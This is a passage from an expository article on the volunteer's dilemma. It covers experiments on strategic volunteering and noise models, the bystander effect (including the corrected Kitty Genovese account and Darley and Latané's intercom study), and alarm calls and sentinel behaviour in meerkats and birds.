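A deeper difficulty is that workers who were surer that someone else would act volunteered more often, not less. Each extra percentage point in that belief went with a volunteering rate half a point higher. Hillenbrand and colleagues call this conditional volunteering and think people didn't want to look lazy, to themselves or to the employer, when they believed their colleagues were willing. The causation may also run the other way, since people who have decided to volunteer may assume that others will do the same.

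Hillenbrand and colleagues also suspected that the job affected whether people volunteered, because the ratings were for real research. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some that nobody would use the volunteer's work and reminded others that it was useful.

| | Team of 3 | Team of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Work is useful | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Nobody will use the work | 71.9% | 55.1% |

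The drop was statistically significant only when the work was useless, and Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that a sense of purpose crowds out strategic thinking. The evidence for this is weak, because volunteering fell in both rows and, with about 85 people in each cell, the difference between a drop of 9 points and a drop of 17 could easily be due to chance. The two much larger runs give better evidence that team size had little effect on volunteering for useful work.

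### Small mistakes by many people

Goeree and Holt explain the gap with quantal response equilibrium, the model of noisy choices introduced earlier. They illustrate the model with a diagram of two curves. The horizontal axis shows p, the probability that each player volunteers, and the vertical axis shows how much more a player earns on average by volunteering than by holding back.

One curve shows the actual advantage of volunteering, Uq^(n−1) − K. As p rises, it falls from U − K, when nobody else volunteers, to −K, when everyone else is certain to volunteer. The exact equilibrium is where the curve crosses zero.

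The other curve shows the advantage needed for an error-prone player to volunteer with probability p. It is zero at p = ½, because a player who sees no difference between the options is equally likely to choose either. It rises without limit towards p = 1 and falls without limit towards p = 0. The two curves cross at the quantal response equilibrium, where players who volunteer with probability p create exactly the advantage needed for them to volunteer with that probability.

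Adding players lowers the first curve, so the crossing moves left and each player volunteers less. But the first curve never falls below −K, so the crossing can't move left of the point where the second curve reaches −K. That point sets a minimum rate of volunteering, which keeps large groups from failing.

Suppose U is 10, K is 3, and a player picks the better option 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and 95% of the time when it is better by 3. (This is the *logit* rule, in which each extra unit of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by about 2.7.)

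| Players | Volunteering: exact | Volunteering: with noise | Nobody volunteers: exact | Nobody volunteers: with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 64% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 26% | 31% | 22% | 15% |
| 10 | 13% | 19% | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 29% | 3% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 30% | 0.6% |

Each of the hundred households on the street makes a needless call only one time in twenty, but together they make five calls on average, compared with about 1.2 in the exact equilibrium. This happens even though no household intends to rescue the others.

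Goeree and Holt compare the volunteer's dilemma to jury voting. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, one vote to acquit saves an innocent defendant, and each doubtful juror can leave that vote to somebody else. In Nash equilibrium, larger juries therefore convict innocent people more often. Subjects in a laboratory version did vote strategically, but larger juries didn't convict the innocent more often, and a quantal response model doesn't predict that they would.

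### People who want to be the one

The extra volunteers may also be acting deliberately. Bergstrom and colleagues designed an experiment to find people who would rather do a good deed themselves than let somebody else do it. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to everyone except one unlucky member. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that the unlucky member would receive $10 minus that sum, leaving the two with equal amounts. Only the first to volunteer would pay.

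Subjects had 30 seconds in which they could volunteer at any moment or not at all, without seeing what the others were doing. Their timing reveals their motive. Someone who wants the deed done but would prefer another person to do it should wait until the last instant, to give everyone else the chance to go first. Only someone who wants to be the one to do it should volunteer at the first instant.

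Bergstrom and colleagues call people who volunteer at the first instant *let-me-do-it* types and those who would act only if nobody else did *last-resort* types. *No-not-me* types would rather leave the deed undone. The researchers estimated the share of no-not-me types from rounds in which only one person could help. Helping cost $1 or $4, and they either kept everyone anonymous or told the whole room at the end who had paid.

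| Type | $1, anonymous | $1, payer named | $4, anonymous | $4, payer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let-me-do-it | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Last-resort | 38% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| No-not-me | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |
| Chose a moment in between | 19% | 18% | 12% | 16% |

(Bergstrom and colleagues print 15% for last-resort types in the anonymous $4 version, but the other three shares leave 33%, which the table uses.)

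When the room would learn who had paid, raising the cost to $4 cut the share of let-me-do-it types from 36% to 19%. When nobody would learn, the share fell from 22% to 15%, a drop that could be chance. Naming the payer therefore raised the share by 14 percentage points when helping was cheap but by only 4 when it was expensive, so some people do want credit if it doesn't cost much.

The share of people who volunteered at the first instant didn't change detectably with group size, as one would expect if they don't care whether anyone else would step in. With a constant share, larger groups are more likely to include at least one such person. If 15% of people are like this, a group of ten has none of them about 20% of the time, but a group of thirty has none less than 1% of the time. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that such people can keep blood banks and Wikipedia going, where people who volunteer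 only as a last resort might reason that somebody else will contribute. Subjects on a bone marrow registry were 14 percentage points more likely than others to volunteer at the first instant, though only 23 subjects were on one.

Even so, some first-instant volunteers didn't want to pay. After each round, the experimenters asked volunteers whether they would rather pay themselves or have someone else who had volunteered at the same moment pay. In three of the four versions, about a quarter of the first-instant volunteers preferred the other person to pay. In the version with a $4 cost and public naming, about half did. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that these people think stepping forward at once is right whatever the outcome, and that they get their satisfaction from volunteering rather than from helping.

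The design also differs from the power cut in ways that could encourage volunteering. Someone has visibly lost out, a volunteer may not have to pay, and the donors receive no money from the good deed. In Kopányi-Peuker's large groups, every extra volunteer paid the full cost and helped nobody, yet about a fifth of subjects still volunteered.

### Telling the accounts apart

Noise and generosity both keep the volunteering rate from falling close to zero in large groups, so the finding that large groups rarely fail to produce a volunteer can't be used to tell them apart. Small groups offer a better test. Noise pulls the rate towards 50%, so a quantal response equilibrium must lie between the exact equilibrium and 50%, however large the errors are. Noise therefore lowers volunteering in small groups where the exact equilibrium is above 50%, while generosity should raise it in groups of every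 size.

Noise and generosity therefore predict different results when the exact equilibrium is above 50%, as it is in pairs with a low cost. In Healy and Pate's experiment, people in pairs with equal costs of 20 cents volunteered 51% of the time, when the exact equilibrium was 80%. Noise can explain this shortfall, but generosity can't. In Franzen's small groups, people volunteered more often than noise predicts. With a cost ratio of one half, people in pairs should volunteer exactly 50% of the time at any level of noise, and 65% did. In groups of three, noise can raise the rate to at most 50%, and 58% volunteered. With about 25 people per group size, neither excess is large enough to rule out noise.

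The logit rule with a single level of noise doesn't fit all of Kopányi-Peuker's experiment. If the noise is set to match the 21% who volunteered in the group of 103 at a cost of €5, the rule predicts about 11% in a large group at €8, where 18% volunteered. It also predicts 40% in groups of three at €5, where 31% volunteered. A different rule for errors might fit better.

Guha's pessimists fit the cost result more easily, because they volunteer at any cost below U. A model from *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* also fits it more easily. The model borrows a rule from Osborne and Rubinstein, in which each player tries both options once and then keeps whichever paid more. Holding back pays more unless nobody else volunteered when the player tried it, so the chance of volunteering equals the chance that no one else does, and the cost has no effect. Solving p = q^(n−1) gives a volunteering rate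 of 38% in groups of 3, 13% in groups of 15 and 3% in groups of 100. The model correctly predicts that the chance that nobody volunteers falls as groups grow, from 25% in pairs to 3% in groups of 100, but far more than 3% of people volunteer in groups that large.

Following the same people over many rounds reveals more than comparing averages. If everyone were equally prone to mistakes, they would end up volunteering at similar rates. Goeree and colleagues instead found large, lasting differences between individuals, and had to add varying propensities to volunteer to their noise model. This brings the two accounts closer together, because Goeree and Holt's noise can include unseen motives, such as a sense of duty that varies from person to person. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect (2021)* likewise attributes the more reliable help in larger groups to a mixture of altruistic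 and selfish people.

Researchers still disagree about whether people who volunteer needlessly are making a mistake they would want to correct. An experimenter could find out by telling subjects that somebody else has already volunteered and asking whether they still want to. Subjects who had volunteered out of caution or because they misjudged the odds would withdraw, but a let-me-do-it type would still volunteer and pay.

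## Bystanders in emergencies

When several strangers see a man collapse in the street, one call is enough to bring an ambulance, and a second only wastes the caller's time. U is the value a stranger places on the man's rescue, and K is the trouble of calling. The strangers are in a volunteer's dilemma only if U is greater than K for each of them.

Pol Campos-Mercade, in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, points out that this explanation rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that witnesses help because they care about the victim's welfare. Witnesses who instead want to be the one to help have no reason to leave the call to anyone else. The second is that witnesses realise the others care too. A woman who believes she is the only person on the street who cares will call at once, however many people are around her.

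K varies a great deal between emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, list physical harm, public embarrassment, dealings with the police and lost days of work among the things witnesses fear. The danger may be smaller than people imagine. According to *Cross-national CCTV footage shows low victimization risk for bystander interveners*, only 3.6% of the 417 people who stepped into 93 filmed disputes were physically harmed. But those people may have stepped in when it was safer to do so, and a frightened witness doesn't know these figures.

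Darley and Latané also separate reporting an emergency from intervening directly, for example by breaking up a fight. Reporting is more like the power cut, because anybody can do it and one report is usually enough. Breaking up a fight, like moving the fallen tree, may take several people.

### The murder of Kitty Genovese

In the early hours of 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York. Two weeks later the *New York Times* ran the story under a headline that began "37 Who Saw Murder Didn't Call the Police". The article itself reported that 38 respectable citizens watched for more than half an hour while Moseley attacked Genovese three times, and that only one of them called the police, after she was dead.

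Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked this account against the trial records and the research of Joseph De May, a lawyer and local historian. Prosecutors called five residents of the apartments overlooking the street, and only three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together. One saw two people standing close together and went back to bed. Another saw a man kneeling over a woman and shouted at him, and Moseley ran off. None of the three reported seeing a stabbing.

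Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of their sight. Moseley came back and attacked her a second and last time in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it. She was still alive when the police arrived.

It is still uncertain whether anybody rang the police after the first attack on Kitty Genovese. A man who was 15 at the time later swore that his father had, and other residents made similar claims. New York had no 911 number then, and officers were sometimes rude to people who rang the local station. Manning and colleagues don't think these late recollections settle the matter. Their correction also doesn't clear the whole neighbourhood, since an assistant district attorney at the time believed more than 38 people might have heard the screams.

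In the newspaper's account, the murder was a volunteer's dilemma in which everybody held back. The corrected story fits the game less well. Witnesses can weigh U against K only if they know that someone needs rescuing, and most of these witnesses had only heard a scream or caught a glimpse. One of them volunteered by shouting, and Moseley's flight may have persuaded the others that the danger was over. If the father did ring the police, then a volunteer failed to bring help, whereas in the game one volunteer is always enough.

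Manning and colleagues found the old version in all ten of the popular psychology textbooks they examined. They stress that the experiments it inspired don't depend on it.

### A seizure over the intercom

In the most famous of those experiments, Darley and Latané staged an emergency in which witnesses knew of one another but couldn't see what the others were doing. They told New York University students, each sitting alone in a small room, that they would discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked, and went silent after about two minutes.

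All the voices except the student's own were recordings. Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, and others believed that one or four other people were also listening. The experimenters timed how long each student took to come out and report the seizure to an assistant at the end of the corridor.

The last column below shows the chance that at least one member of a group would have reported the emergency, calculated with Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is one student's chance of reporting and n is the number of witnesses.

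| Witnesses, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the victim fell silent | Average time to report | Chance that anyone would have reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to act when others could, a pattern now called the *bystander effect*. The victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure hardly changed, but he would have waited longer for it. By 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had come out, compared with none of those who thought there were five witnesses.

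These results look like the symmetric equilibrium, but they are too few to test it. If the 62% rate with two witnesses is an equilibrium rate, the cost ratio is 0.38, and each of five witnesses should report 21% of the time. At that rate, about three of the thirteen students would have reported, and four did.

### Feeling less responsible, or leaving it to others

Darley and Latané suggested several reasons why people might be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A lone witness feels all the pressure to help and would take all the blame for not helping, while a group shares both. They also thought a witness who can't see the others may assume that one of them is already dealing with the emergency and that another helper would only get in the way.

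Diffusion of responsibility is the sharing of pressure and blame among witnesses. In the game, it lowers U, because part of what a witness gains from a rescue is freedom from guilt, and a witness would feel less guilt when four other people are equally at fault. A player who holds back strategically may care just as much in a crowd as alone, but x, the chance that nobody else will act, changes.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when a witness learns that the other four are certain to do nothing. Strategic holding back depends on how many others will probably help, so for a strategic player x is then 1, and acting is as urgent as it would be with nobody else there. Diffusion of responsibility depends on how many others could help, so someone whose sense of duty has shrunk might still do nothing, since four other people could have acted.

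The students' own accounts support neither explanation very well. Those in the larger groups knew that others were listening but denied that it made any difference. The ones who never came out often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still unable to decide whether to help.

A sense of shared responsibility may also be too weak to change much by itself. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* describes a Spanish survey in which about 1,560 people imagined witnessing such violence, either alone or with others present. Those who imagined other witnesses rated the bystander's responsibility lower on average, at 5.14 instead of 5.45. Their stated intention to call the police was only slightly lower, at 5.91 instead of 6.01, a difference that could be due to chance.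 People may be less willing to help in a real emergency than they say they are in a questionnaire.

Psychologists have two further explanations, both involving doubt about whether there is an emergency. Witnesses may fear looking foolish if they have misread the scene, or they may see other people standing calmly by and conclude that nothing is wrong. Doubt was common even in the intercom experiment, where 26 of 65 students said they hadn't known exactly what was happening and 20 had suspected the emergency was fake.

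### Paying to stop somebody else's loss

Campos-Mercade designed an experiment without this doubt. Eighty people at the University of Copenhagen each played either a victim or a bystander throughout. A victim began with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped or 20 seconds had passed. Each of the one, two or four bystanders privately chose how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. Whoever chose the shortest wait lost 4 points, as did anyone who tied for it. Unlike most laboratory versions of the game, this one gave bystanders no money when the victim was saved, so any U had to come from their own concern for the victim.

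If everybody cares equally, theory predicts that larger groups are worse for the victim. Suppose each bystander values the victim's points as much as their own. A bystander who helps now loses 4 points. One who waits another second loses nothing if somebody else helps, but 5 points if nobody does, because the victim loses a point and the bystander must still help. Helping and waiting are equally good when the chance that nobody else helps in that second is 4/5. Each bystander therefore has a 20% chance of helping in any given second if there is one other bystander, and about a 7% chance if there are three others. The chance that somebody helps in that second is 36% for the pair and 26% for the group of four.

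| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Average wait chosen | Victims who got help | Victim's average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 5.6 seconds | 75% | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 9.5 seconds | 93% | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 11.0 seconds | 98% | 3.2 seconds |

(The averages count "never" as 20 seconds.) Bystanders waited longer when more people could help, much as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, victims were more likely to get help from a larger group, and if anything they got it sooner, though the differences in timing could be chance. The same patterns appeared when the bystanders played in real time.

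Campos-Mercade attributes the second result to people who never help. Bystanders who refused when alone also refused in 87% of their other choices. If 30% of people never help, a victim would find no willing helper 30% of the time with one bystander, 9% with two and less than 1% with four. The observed rates were 25%, 7% and 2%.

Campos-Mercade argues that people who felt less responsible in a group would stop helping, whereas most bystanders in the experiment only delayed. They still accepted the task and hoped that someone else would act first. This is good evidence of strategic waiting, but a late choice doesn't always show that someone still feels responsible. Some bystanders in groups offered to step in after 16 to 19 seconds, when they would have paid 4 points to save the victim at most 4. Campos-Mercade suspects that they wanted to avoid seeing themselves as people who never help,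 while expecting never to have to pay. Refusals also rose in groups, from 25% to 35%, which diffusion of responsibility could explain.

The stakes were also tiny, with four points worth one Danish krone (about 14 euro cents), and no one was in danger. The experiment shows that strategic waiting can produce the bystander effect among people who fully understand the situation. It can't measure how much of the effect in a real emergency comes from strategy and how much from doubt, fear or a weaker sense of duty, and Campos-Mercade doesn't rule out those other causes in other settings.

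### When an extra witness helps the victim

A second witness may improve a victim's chances by being willing to help when the first isn't, but may also reduce them by giving a willing witness an excuse to wait.

Let s be the share of people who would help if they were alone, and assume that witnesses can recognise one another as helpers or not. A lone witness fails the victim with probability 1 − s. Two witnesses fail if neither is a helper, or if both are helpers and both hold back, so their chance of failure is (1 − s)² + s²(K/U)². This is lower than 1 − s as long as

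s < 1/(1 + (K/U)²)

With a cost ratio of 0.3, the victim is better off with two witnesses than with one unless more than 92% of people would help alone. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) uses a laboratory experiment and data from field experiments on bystanders, and also finds that groups do worse than individuals when most individuals would do the right thing.

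This may be why extra witnesses did so little for the victim on the intercom. Every student who thought nobody else was listening eventually reported the seizure, so extra witnesses could not make eventual help more likely. In Copenhagen, a quarter of lone bystanders did nothing, and the presence of others improved the victim's chances of getting help a good deal. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result for gifts of money. People gave less often when others could give too, but the recipients ended up better off.

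### Fights on camera

Experimenters can't stage a real assault, so the best evidence on violence comes from street cameras. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 recordings of conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and nearly four of them tried to calm things down or helped a victim. At least one did so in 91% of the conflicts. This rate was similar in all three cities, though people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

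Philpot and colleagues found that each extra bystander was associated with about 10% higher odds that somebody would help. This link may not be causal, since an alarming fight might attract both a crowd and helpers. The study controlled for how long each conflict lasted, but its recordings come mostly from nightlife districts, where many bystanders may have been drinking. Nobody helped in 9% of the conflicts, though some of these may not be failures, since a mild quarrel can end without help.

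Those figures describe the chance that at least one person helps. To find out whether each person is less likely to act in a crowd, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, studied 764 bystanders in footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. Each bystander was less likely to step in when more were present, although the researchers had expected company to embolden people in a dangerous situation. Somebody still intervened in 85% of the assaults, but that figure includes people who joined in the violence, so it isn't a rate of help. Roughly three in ten of the interveners did something aggressive.

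A crowd can therefore make each person in it less likely to help but the victim more likely to get help. Laboratory games with real money show the same pattern, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium a larger group fails more often. If 16 identical players in that equilibrium failed 9% of the time, K would be about a tenth of U, and only about two would step in on average, instead of nearly four.

Those extra helpers were probably useful. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites camera research in which bystanders were more successful at calming violence when there were more of them and they worked together. Liebst and colleagues also mention a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, in which the bystander effect weakened or reversed in dangerous emergencies. One explanation is that other people offer physical support. In that case, the presence of others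 lowers K, much as a larger fleet does for navies facing pirates, and a street fight is a poor example of the volunteer's dilemma.

Other findings do fit the idea that witnesses weigh U against K. The anthropologist Marie Rosenkrantz Lindegaard, one of the camera researchers, reports that people who know the victim or the attacker are up to twenty times as likely to intervene. In *Bystanders form a resource for public safety* (2025), she adds that bystanders intervene much less often in shop robberies than in street assaults. She suggests that there is less to gain by stepping in, since a robbery usually ends once the robber has the money, and that a robber is more likely to threaten bystanders' lives.

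The footage Philpot and colleagues studied was silent, however, so they could not count spoken appeals or warnings that someone was calling the police. Their study therefore provides the least evidence about help that needs only one volunteer.

A cardiac arrest comes closer to that case, because someone first needs to raise the alarm. According to *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, people were less willing to run for help or fetch a defibrillator when others were present, and even less willing when one of the others seemed competent. They are leaving the job to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, as the high-cost players did in Diekmann's experiment. But their willingness to use the defibrillator was low and did not change when others were present. For an untrained person who is afraid of doing harm, K may exceed U for that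 task, in which case the number of other people present doesn't matter.

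## Alarm calls and sentinels in animal groups

An animal that notices a hawk faces much the same choice as a witness to an accident. It can raise the alarm at some risk to itself, or keep quiet and leave the alarm to another group member. Biologists measure U and K in *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring an animal can expect, and assume that natural selection favours whichever behaviour leaves more of them, so the animal doesn't have to work out the odds. In the symmetric equilibrium, calling and keeping quiet give equal fitness, so neither spreads at the expense of the other.

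In Archetti's alarm-call game, U is the damage an attack does if no animal calls, and K is what an animal loses by calling. Among unrelated animals, the game works the same way as the power cut example, but animals often live with relatives, which changes the equilibrium.

### Calling for relatives

A gene for alarm calling can spread if the calls save relatives that carry copies of it. This effect depends on *relatedness*, r, which is 0.5 between full siblings, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0 between strangers. An animal's *inclusive fitness* is its own payoff plus each relative's payoff multiplied by r.

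A call makes a difference only if none of the other n − 1 animals calls, which has probability q^(n−1). In that case it saves the caller U, and it also saves U for each of the others, which the caller counts at r. Archetti showed that calling and keeping quiet are then equally good when

K = q^(n−1) × U × [1 + r(n − 1)]

If r is 0, this is the ordinary equilibrium condition. If r is 1, as among clones, each animal gives the others' losses the same weight as its own, so this becomes the condition for the best common rule. Families fall between these two cases.

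The table gives the chance that nobody calls when K is 5 and U is 10. In the last column, U is 10 only in a pair and falls by 5% with each extra member, for reasons explained below.

| Group size | Unrelated | Full siblings | Full siblings, shrinking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 35.4% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| 5 | 42.0% | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| 15 | 47.6% | 5.1% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 49.3% | 1.8% | 22.3% |

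Among full siblings facing constant damage, the probability that no animal calls rises slightly as the group grows from two to three, then falls as it grows further. Each animal still calls less often in a larger group, but every extra sibling is another relative that a call can save, and this eventually outweighs the incentive to leave the call to others.

Relatedness can also produce volunteers when K is as large as U, since K only has to be less than U[1 + r(n − 1)]. Archetti notes that the amoeba cells that die to form a stalk must therefore be related to some degree. He also sees a volunteer's dilemma in making other microbial products, including the digestive enzyme that yeast cells share, the sticky polymers that some bacteria release, and the replication enzymes of viruses that infect the same cell. Because cells don't choose, p is the share of cells that make the product. One cell's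 output may not be enough, as with the bacterial toxin described earlier.

### A best group size that doesn't last

Each member of a larger group may lose less from an attack, because a predator that catches one animal leaves the others alone. Archetti considered a loss that shrinks as the group grows, as in the last column of the table. There, the risk that no animal calls rises at first, falls to its lowest point at fifteen animals, and then rises again. Beyond fifteen, each animal has so little to lose that the extra relatives no longer make up for it.

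Fifteen is therefore the best size for getting the alarm raised, but the group will grow past it because outsiders gain by joining. Each animal's average loss per predator, counting both calls and attacks, is about 1.2 in a group of fifteen and about 0.3 in a group of fifty. The volunteer's dilemma by itself sets no limit on this growth. Archetti contrasts the dilemma with other theories of group size, in which competition for food or a build-up of parasites eventually makes joining unprofitable.

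Archetti suggests that residents might turn newcomers away once the group reaches the size at which some animal is most likely to call. But selection does not act on that chance, and on these figures residents also lose less in the larger group. They would need another reason to exclude newcomers, such as that food is short or that a stranger lowers the group's average relatedness.

Whether an intermediate group size is best also depends on how quickly the damage shrinks as the group grows. If the predator always takes exactly one animal, U halves whenever the group doubles. Among full siblings, the risk that no animal calls then rises with group size, from 11% in a pair to 23% in a group of three, so no intermediate size is best.

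Evolution may also work against callers in a way that the equilibrium does not account for. A caller who makes the difference gains U − K, but every other member gains U, so calling never improves an animal's position relative to its companions. This matters when those companions are its only competitors. Konrad and Morath (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, modelled a small, closed population in which one individual dies at a time and more successful individuals are more likely to leave a replacement. Whenever two types compete, the type that volunteers less often is more likely to take over. In a population of two, where U is twice K, a type that never volunteers has a two-in-three chance of taking over from one that always does. The disadvantage of volunteering is smaller in small groups and when U is large compared with K. The model treats the whole population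 as a single group, so it suits an isolated colony better than a species whose many groups compete with one another.

Field tests of the alarm-call game are rare. In a 2019 study cited by Konrad and Morath, Alexander Mielke, Catherine Crockford and Roman Wittig set out model snakes for wild sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey, to find. They considered several motives for calling, including advertising the caller's own strength, and their results were consistent with the volunteer's dilemma.

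### Does a meerkat on guard make a sacrifice?

The meerkat, a small mongoose that lives in groups in the deserts of southern Africa, is the best-known animal lookout. Meerkats dig for insects and other small prey, and they can't scan for eagles and jackals with their heads in a hole (Rauber and Manser, 2017, *Discrete call types referring to predation risk*). Now and then one meerkat stops digging, climbs a mound or a tree, and watches for predators while the others feed. Biologists call this animal a *sentinel*.

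Sentinel behaviour looks like a volunteer's dilemma, with one hungry lookout protecting everybody else. Biologists used to explain it mainly by kinship or the exchange of favours. In *Coordination of safe, selfish sentinels based on mutual benefits*, Bednekoff (2001) argued instead that a sentinel climbs up for its own safety. In two earlier studies of groups with sentinels, a sentinel was the first to detect an approaching predator more than 92% of the time.

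Bednekoff's model starts with an animal that lives alone and divides its time between feeding and watching from a high perch. Food has value only if the animal survives to use it. The best share of time to spend feeding is 1/(n × d), where n is the number of attacks the animal expects and d is how much being on the perch lowers its chance of dying in each one. Suppose it expects 16 attacks, and misses half of them while feeding but only an eighth from the perch. The perch then lowers its risk by 3/8 per attack, so it should feed for 1/(16 × 3/8), or one sixth, of the time. It should spend the other five sixths on guard, even though it has no group to protect.

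Suppose the animal now has a companion, and when only one of them has seen the predator, the other learns of it from that one three times out of four. If neither has seen it, the predator is equally likely to take either. The table gives an animal's chance of dying in each attack.

| | Companion feeds | Companion guards |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Feed | 18.8% | 14.1% |

A sentinel is three times as safe as the companion it is guarding. The companion's risk also falls, from 18.8% to 14.1%, but only as a side effect of the sentinel protecting itself. Biologists call this *by-product mutualism*. With these numbers, the two animals do best if they take equal turns, with one always on the perch while the other feeds.

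Sentinels take turns instead of going up and coming down together. Bednekoff found that taking turns is better whenever a warning gets through more than half the time, whatever the other values are. If warnings rarely get through, an animal feeding below a sentinel gains little from it and does better with a companion as unwary as itself, because the predator may take the companion instead. This may be why many bird flocks have no sentinels, since their members often can't tell whether a bird has taken off in alarm or is just leaving.

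### What the meerkats did

Clutton-Brock, O'Riain and colleagues tested this explanation on wild meerkats in *Selfish sentinels in cooperative mammals* (1999) and found that guards used safe sites. *Guarding Behavior in Meerkats* (Short, 2021), a teaching case based on the study, reports that no predator attacked a meerkat on raised guard in more than 2,000 hours of observation. Solitary meerkats spent as much time on guard as those in groups, which is hard to explain if the purpose of guarding is to protect others.

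For 30 days, the researchers also fed 25 grams of hard-boiled egg a day to half of the helpers (adults that don't normally breed) in six groups. The fed helpers guarded more than the unfed helpers in the same groups and returned to guard sooner after their last turn. Meerkats seldom took two turns in a row, but they followed no regular rota.

The egg experiment shows that guarding takes time away from feeding, and that a well-fed animal is more willing to give up that time. As Bednekoff acknowledges, it doesn't show who benefits, since an animal guarding for its family would also guard more when well fed. The solitary guards are stronger evidence of a selfish benefit. *The sentinel behaviour of Arabian babbler floaters* adds a second species, describing birds that had lost their groups and were living alone. All of them kept watch, and they gave alarm calls at the same rate as when they had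 companions to warn. They may call when alone because a call lets the predator know that the bird has seen it.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues conclude that guarding may be the best thing a meerkat can do once its stomach is full, if no other animal is on guard. A player in the volunteer's dilemma likewise acts only if nobody else will. But Bednekoff's numbers show that this rule holds only for some meerkats. Guarding lowers an animal's risk by about 14 percentage points if its companion is feeding and by about 11 if its companion is already on guard. A very hungry animal might accept 20 points of extra risk for a meal, so it should feed whatever its companion does. An animal that has just eaten might accept only 5, so it should guard whatever its companion does. Only an animal that would accept between 11 and 14 points should guard if its companion is feeding and feed if its companion is on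 guard.

Two conditions of the volunteer's dilemma therefore hold fairly well. One lookout can warn the whole group, and an animal has less reason to guard when another is already doing so. But K is often not positive. A well-fed meerkat on a mound gives up food it doesn't much want and is safer there than on the ground, so it has no reason to wish another meerkat had gone up instead. K also changes over the day with each animal's hunger.

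However, Mann and Ben-Mocha (2015) object in *Safe and selfish sentinels?* that models of selfish sentinels allow an animal only to feed or to guard, when it could also hide under cover. If hiding is safer than guarding from a perch, a full animal that guards gives up some safety, and K is positive after all. To measure K, researchers would have to compare guarding with the animal's next best option, which for a full animal may be hiding in a burrow.

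### Guarding for others and against rivals

A guard's own safety doesn't explain all guarding. The University of Cambridge's *Research suggests meerkat predator-scanning behaviour is altruistic* describes a study in which Peter Santema and Tim Clutton-Brock watched helpers just before and just after the dominant female's pups began joining the group's foraging trips. The helpers suddenly became more vigilant once the pups were there. Their hunger and the safety of the mound had presumably changed little, so Santema concluded that they were also motivated to protect others. Pups might also attract predators, which would put helpers in more danger, but the simplest reading is that a helper's U includes the survival of young relatives.

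Meerkat sentinels also make soft calls while on guard. When Rauber and Manser played recordings of these calls to group members that were feeding, short, common notes led the listeners to feed more and look around less, while rarer, longer calls made them more watchful but did not cause them to flee. A sentinel guarding only for its own safety would have no obvious need to keep the others informed. Bednekoff thinks such calls help the animals coordinate to their mutual benefit but don't explain why guarding first arose.

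If animals guard to impress one another, they should guard more when they have an audience. Arbon, Kern and colleagues (2020) tested this on wild dwarf mongooses in *Context-dependent contributions to sentinel behaviour*. They played 20 animals the sounds of a high-ranking group member of the opposite sex feeding nearby, and the animals guarded less. A nearby companion may make an animal feel safer, or the animal may leave the guarding to its companion, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In a second experiment, mongooses guarded more after eating a quarter of a boiled egg, and also guarded more after hearing squirrels' alarm calls, which fits the idea that they respond to hunger and danger.

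A sentinel can also look out for rivals. Walker, York and Young (2016), in *Sexually selected sentinels?*, studied white-browed sparrow weavers, birds of the Kalahari that live in groups of two to twelve with one breeding pair. Dominant males spent about 13% of their time on guard and subordinate males less than 2%, and age didn't explain the difference. Almost all threats to a dominant male's position and paternity come from males outside the group.

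Walker and colleagues then played the song of an unfamiliar male to ten pairs. Once the pairs had gone back to feeding, the males guarded far more than before, but they didn't do so after a recording of background noise. Males already on guard when a song began started singing with their mates after about 13 seconds, whereas males on the ground took about 27 seconds to fly up to a perch and nearly another minute to start singing. Only the dominant male gains from keeping rivals away from his mate. This private benefit lowers his K, and may make it negative when a rival is nearby, even if a subordinate could watch for hawks just as well.

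Some birds may compete to stand guard. According to *Competition over guarding in the Arabian babbler (Turdoides squamiceps), a cooperative breeder*, a group usually has a single sentinel, often on a bare branch high above the canopy where it can see and be seen from far away. If babblers compete for that perch, each would rather guard than leave it to another, which is the reverse of a volunteer's dilemma. Walker and colleagues saw no such competition in sparrow weavers, where no bird attacked a sentinel and turns on guard never overlapped.

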